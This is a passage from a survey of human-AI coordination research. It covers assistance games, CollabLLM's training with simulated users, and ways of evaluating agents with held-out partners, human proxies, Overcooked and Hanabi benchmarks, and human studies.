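The person can also help the agent learn. A cook who knows the helper is watching might reach for a tomato earlier than necessary to signal their goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that acting as if alone is not always the best strategy for the pair, because a slightly less efficient action may give the agent much more information. This resembles Dragan and colleagues' legible motion, with the roles reversed.

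Exact solutions are only feasible for small assistance games. In the building task that Laidlaw and colleagues used for AssistanceZero, the hidden $\theta$ is the house plan, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. The assistant can't keep a probability for each one, so it relies on its network to predict the person's actions and the rewards. It uses these predictions in a search based on AlphaZero, the self-play program for chess and Go.

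This design separates learning about the goal from learning how to help. Suppose a correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Placing a block raises the expected score only if the assistant is more than 50% sure the block is correct, so an untrained assistant does best by placing nothing. The PPO assistant got stuck doing this. AssistanceZero's network can improve its predictions by watching the person build, even while the assistant does nothing. It can also learn from corrections, because when a person removes a block, their plan probably has no such block there.

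The assistant needs a simulated person to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared three kinds. The first learned or planned to maximise reward, which gave it skill but no human habits. The second imitated recordings of people and copied their mistakes along with their habits. The third used piKL to combine reward maximisation with imitation, and it produced the best assistant.

In the user study, people rated an assistant trained by imitation well below AssistanceZero. Copying human helpers teaches an assistant which block usually comes next, but does not teach it to hold back when it is unsure.

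### Language models trained with simulated users

A person who asks a language model for help with a document also has a goal that the model can't see. Developers commonly train such models to give the reply that people rate highest at that moment, which favours a complete answer over a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for how the whole conversation turns out. A second language model plays a user with a goal $g$, and the training method simulates several ways in which the conversation could continue after reply $m$:

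$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations}}\left[R(\text{whole conversation} \mid g)\right]$$

The reward $R$ combines the quality of the result, the length of the conversation, and a rating of how well the model engages the user. Reinforcement learning then makes replies with high rewards more likely.

Suppose a finished document is worth 10 points and each extra message from the user subtracts 1. If the model writes a draft right away, the draft has a 40% chance of being right, and otherwise the user needs three more messages to correct it. This approach averages 8.2 points. If the model asks a question first, the user has to write one more message, but the draft is then right 90% of the time, and the average rises to 8.7 points. A reward based only on the reply would give the question no points, because a question doesn't produce a document.

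In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with a model's help, this training raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The model was a small Llama model from 2024, and later models may already ask more of these questions without this training. The method has the same weakness as training with a clone of human play. If simulated users answer every question patiently and precisely, the model can learn to ask more questions than real people will tolerate.

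## How coordination with people is tested

The result of any coordination test depends on who plays the partner. For example, a language model that has learned to ask patient simulated users too many questions can still do well when tested with the same users.

### Four kinds of test partner

| Test partner | Reacts to the agent | Learns from game to game | Behaves like a person |
|---|---|---|---|
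| Held-out agent (one the tested agent never trained with) | Yes | Usually not | Not by design |
| Cloned human proxy | Yes | No | Partly, in familiar situations |
| Replayed recording | No | No | Only while the situation stays as recorded |
| Real person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Testing with held-out agents takes little effort, and cross-play is the most common way to do it. *OvercookedV2* argues that if separate runs of one method can't work with each other, they are unlikely to work with other strangers, let alone people. A high cross-play score is weaker evidence of how agents will do with people than a low one. In Ma and colleagues' card game, some agents understood each other well but rarely gave the hint a person would give. *The Convention Gap* (2026) notes that earlier Hanabi studies also found that success among AI agents need not predict success with people.

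A cloned proxy imitates some human habits, so it can expose conventions that trained agents share only with each other. A proxy with memory can also respond to earlier events in the current game, but it can't learn an agent's habits over several games the way Carroll and colleagues' participants may have.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested spiced self-play with replayed recordings, a common method in driving research, in which the other cars do not react to the agent. If a recorded car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind the agent, and the agent slows to 10 metres per second, the recorded car hits it four seconds later, whereas a person would have braked. Replay can also make an agent look better than it is, because hesitating at a junction may confuse real drivers but has no effect on recorded ones. Replay can test whether an agent keeps clear of other cars, but not whether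 two drivers can settle who goes first.

Real people react and learn, but they cost money and usually play only briefly. Zhang and colleagues paid their participants an average of $19.46 an hour, and each participant played one short game with each agent. Such a study measures how well a person and an agent coordinate when they first play together, but not how well they would coordinate after an hour.

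### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions?

A low cross-play score doesn't show why two agents failed. *OvercookedV2* illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. Whichever she presses, an odd-numbered bulb lights up for one pet and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can guess the pet from the bulb without knowing Alice's habits. But a Bob trained in self-play saw only the bulbs that his own Alice used, and he failed when another Alice lit a different one. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all the Alices.

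To see whether Overcooked agents fail for the same reason, the researchers trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten with varied starting situations. At ten points during training, they had the agents in the second group play each other and saved every tenth situation. Later practice games started from randomly chosen saved situations. Each agent still practised only with copies of itself.

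| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with a copy / with other runs | Varied starts: with a copy / with other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

The paper concludes that these failures come mostly from unfamiliar situations, and that the original Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. *Forced Coordination* supports this best, since the gap there almost disappeared. However, the gap was still 71 points in *Coordination Ring*, down from 118, and 44 points in *Counter Circuit*, down from 104.

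Clashing conventions could explain part of what remains. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained across many layouts had conflicting habits in both kitchens. In *Counter Circuit*, for example, when agents stood below the right-hand pot with an onion, some walked on to the left while others turned to the pot. The shared collection of starting situations may also have pushed the ten agents toward similar habits, so familiarity may not explain all of the improvement.

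For older studies, this affects the explanation of the results more than the results themselves. An agent that delivered more soup with people may have done so because it coped better with untidy counters and idle partners, rather than because it worked out people's conventions. If so, its advantage might disappear in a task where partners have to interpret each other.

Cross-play can also miss failures that people provoke easily. There was almost no gap in *Cramped Room*, but the researchers had also played there with agents published by Carroll and colleagues. When a person left plates on several counters, those agents stopped making progress. They stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down an onion. This was an informal observation of different agents, but cross-play might miss such a failure because trained partners may never leave plates lying around in this way.

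### Kitchens with hidden information

The new version of the game limits how far each cook can see. Several recipes are possible, the game picks one at random, and only a cook near the recipe indicator can read it. The paper adds three kinds of kitchen in which the other cook has to find out what to make:

- In *Grounded Coordination*, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, at a small cost in points.
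- In *Test-Time Protocol Formation*, there is no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct. They can use this to agree on a code during the game.
- In *Demo Cook*, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can put the right ingredient in the pot, and the partner has to understand what this means.

The table gives average scores with agents from other training runs in the simpler version of each kitchen. Scores can fall below zero because wrong deliveries lose points.

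| Method | Grounded Coordination | Test-Time Protocol | Demo Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | −55 | −81 | 36 |
| Self-play with varied starts | −17 | −55 | 112 |
| Other-Play | 4 | −3 | 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 46 | 6 | 1 |

The self-play agents scored between 145 and 172 in these kitchens when paired with copies of themselves. Varied starts helped a lot in *Demo Cook* but left large losses in the other two kitchens, so experience of more situations was not enough. Fictitious Co-Play had only a small pool of partners, which may have held it back. All these scores come from games between agents, so they don't show how people would do. Later work such as *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) has used the simple *Demo Cook* kitchen to study how agents communicate through their behaviour.

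### Choosing partners by the response they require

Test partners can look different and still test the same skill. One cook may insist on fetching plates and another on serving, but both need the agent to fill the pots. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, therefore choose partners by the responses they require:

1. They train candidate partners with private rewards, much as in Hidden-Utility Self-Play, and train a best response to each. The candidates also receive the ordinary reward, which discourages sabotage.
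2. They describe each best response by a list $\theta_i$ of how often it does various things, such as picking up an onion. The similarity between two responses is $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$.
3. They search for a set of partners for which the determinant of $K$ is as large as possible, and add less skilled versions of these partners.

For two lists of length 1 with similarity $c$, the determinant is $1 - c^2$. It is 0 if both partners require the same response and 1 if the responses have nothing in common.

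The method then divides the agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response:

$$\frac{J(\pi, \pi_i)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_i), \pi_i)}$$

One measure divides an agent's score by the best score possible with the same partner. An agent that scores 60 with a weak cook, when 80 is possible, gets 0.75. If it scores 100 with a strong cook, when 200 is possible, it gets 0.5. By this measure, current methods did worse with skilled partners than with less skilled ones, a difference that average scores would tend to hide.

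Wang and colleagues also ranked five training methods by their results with people and compared this ranking with those from simulated partners. In *Coordination Ring*, the rank correlation was 0.90 for both the chosen partners and a human proxy, and 0.70 for self-play agents. In *Counter Circuit*, it was 1.00 for the chosen partners, 0.60 for the human proxy and 0.10 for self-play agents. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, and plain self-play came last with every kind of partner. Designers also have to list the relevant events by hand and may overlook something that people care about.

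### A shared test in Hanabi

Results are hard to compare when every laboratory builds its own human proxy. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* offers four shared proxies, two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player Hanabi. Its developers first trained clones to imitate human play in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. Three-player teams of clones scored zero in about 71% of games, so the developers continued training in self-play with a KL penalty for deviating from the clones, which cut the figure to 0.3%. The two-player proxies still predicted 63% of human moves, 3 to 8 percentage points fewer than the clones did, and gave hints about as often as people do.

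The paper calls games with real people the ultimate validation of the proxies and leaves them to future work. All the recorded players also followed the website's conventions, so a good score with the proxies doesn't show that an agent can play with beginners.

Entrants receive only 3,079 of the games. Fukushima and Puphal have since also used these games to check their measurements of human conventions. The proxies stay on the developers' server. Entrants register their experiment in advance and get one run of 1,000 games, so they can't train against the proxies. The table gives average scores from the original 2025 ranking.

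| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.0 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Self-play with a human anchor | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Plain self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The best two-player agent used no human data. But a best response that the developers trained against a clone trained on the full dataset scored 22.6, so human data helps if there is enough of it. The clone trained on the released games predicted human moves better than any other ranked method but still came last, because predicting people is a different skill from playing well with them. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training in Hanabi and played only 100 games, so its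 scores are a poor guide to current models.

### Designing a study with people

In a *between-participants* study, each person plays with one agent. In a *within-participants* study, each person plays with all of them, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out. Suppose people's average scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and one person's scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 10. If 20 people play one game with each of two agents, the standard error of the difference between the agents is

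$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 10^2}{20}} \approx 3.2$$

With a separate group of 20 people for each agent, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times (20^2 + 10^2)}{20}} \approx 7.1$$

A between-participants study would need 100 people per agent to be as precise.

People improve as they play and carry habits from one partner to the next, so Kang and colleagues balanced the order of the agents across participants. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), which also tested teams of two people and one agent, randomised the order of the agents but gave everyone the kitchens in the same order. Its comparison of agents is fair, but differences in results between kitchens could come from practice.

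*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* tested TALENTS in games of 2,400 steps, while earlier studies had often used 400 or 600. The longer games gave the agents time to adapt and reduced the influence of luck.

The participants' experience affects how an agent compares with human partners. In Hu and colleagues' 2022 study of Hanabi, people of varied skill did better with the agents than with human partners, but experts with more than 500 hours of play did clearly better with each other than with the agents. Each group played few games, so these results are uncertain. To hide which players were agents, the researchers gave everyone random usernames and made the agents wait longer when several moves looked about equally good.

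People don't always say they prefer the agents that score best. Wang and colleagues found that people's rankings of agents generally matched the scores, but the two were only weakly related in Siu and colleagues' larger Hanabi study. Participants in the Fictitious Co-Play study also sometimes preferred an agent other than the one that scored best overall. A ranking based on averages can match the scores even when individual opinions vary widely, so researchers need to report both the ranking and the variation.

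### The same score with a different division of work

Scores and ratings don't show which partner did the work. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) present a library for building grid games and a tool for running them as experiments in a web browser. To demonstrate both, they rebuilt *Cramped Room* and trained an agent by self-play. After exclusions, 23 people played 20 games each with this agent, and 18 pairs of people played 20 games together.

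The pairs of people improved steadily. The scores of the mixed teams didn't change significantly, but people delivered a growing share of the soups, which the scores alone wouldn't have shown. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the task alone, which masked what people were learning.

The researchers present this as a demonstration, and they recruited the two groups separately. Deliveries are also only one step of the job, so a person who delivers every soup may be doing less than the agent that fills the pots. A stricter measure would compare the team's score with the agent's score when its partner stands still. If the team delivers eight soups and the agent delivers seven with an idle partner, the person has added only one.

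### What a convincing test would contain

Simulated partners help researchers find faults before they pay participants. To show that an agent works well with people, researchers need to test it with real people on several tasks, including some that it hasn't trained on. Agents that had trained in a single kitchen failed in Zhang and colleagues' 100 newly generated kitchens. At least one task should give the partners different information, so that they have to interpret each other's actions.

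People should also play with the same agent many times, because either partner may adapt. Pairs of people used for comparison should play equally often and at the same pace, or the results will favour the teams with more practice.

A robustness check should include unusual situations, like those in Knott and colleagues' scripted tests, and measure the worst games as well as the average. In the two-player Hanabi challenge, Other-Play's median score was 19 but its mean was 13.9, which suggests that some games went very badly.

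Such a study need not be expensive in Overcooked. Suppose 60 people each play ten one-minute games with each of three agents and one human partner, split between two kitchens. At the rate Zhang and colleagues paid, 40 minutes of play costs about 13 dollars per person, or 780 dollars in total, not counting instructions, questionnaires and fees. In driving, a failed test could injure someone, so people would first have to meet the agent in a simulator, where they may take risks they would avoid on a real road.
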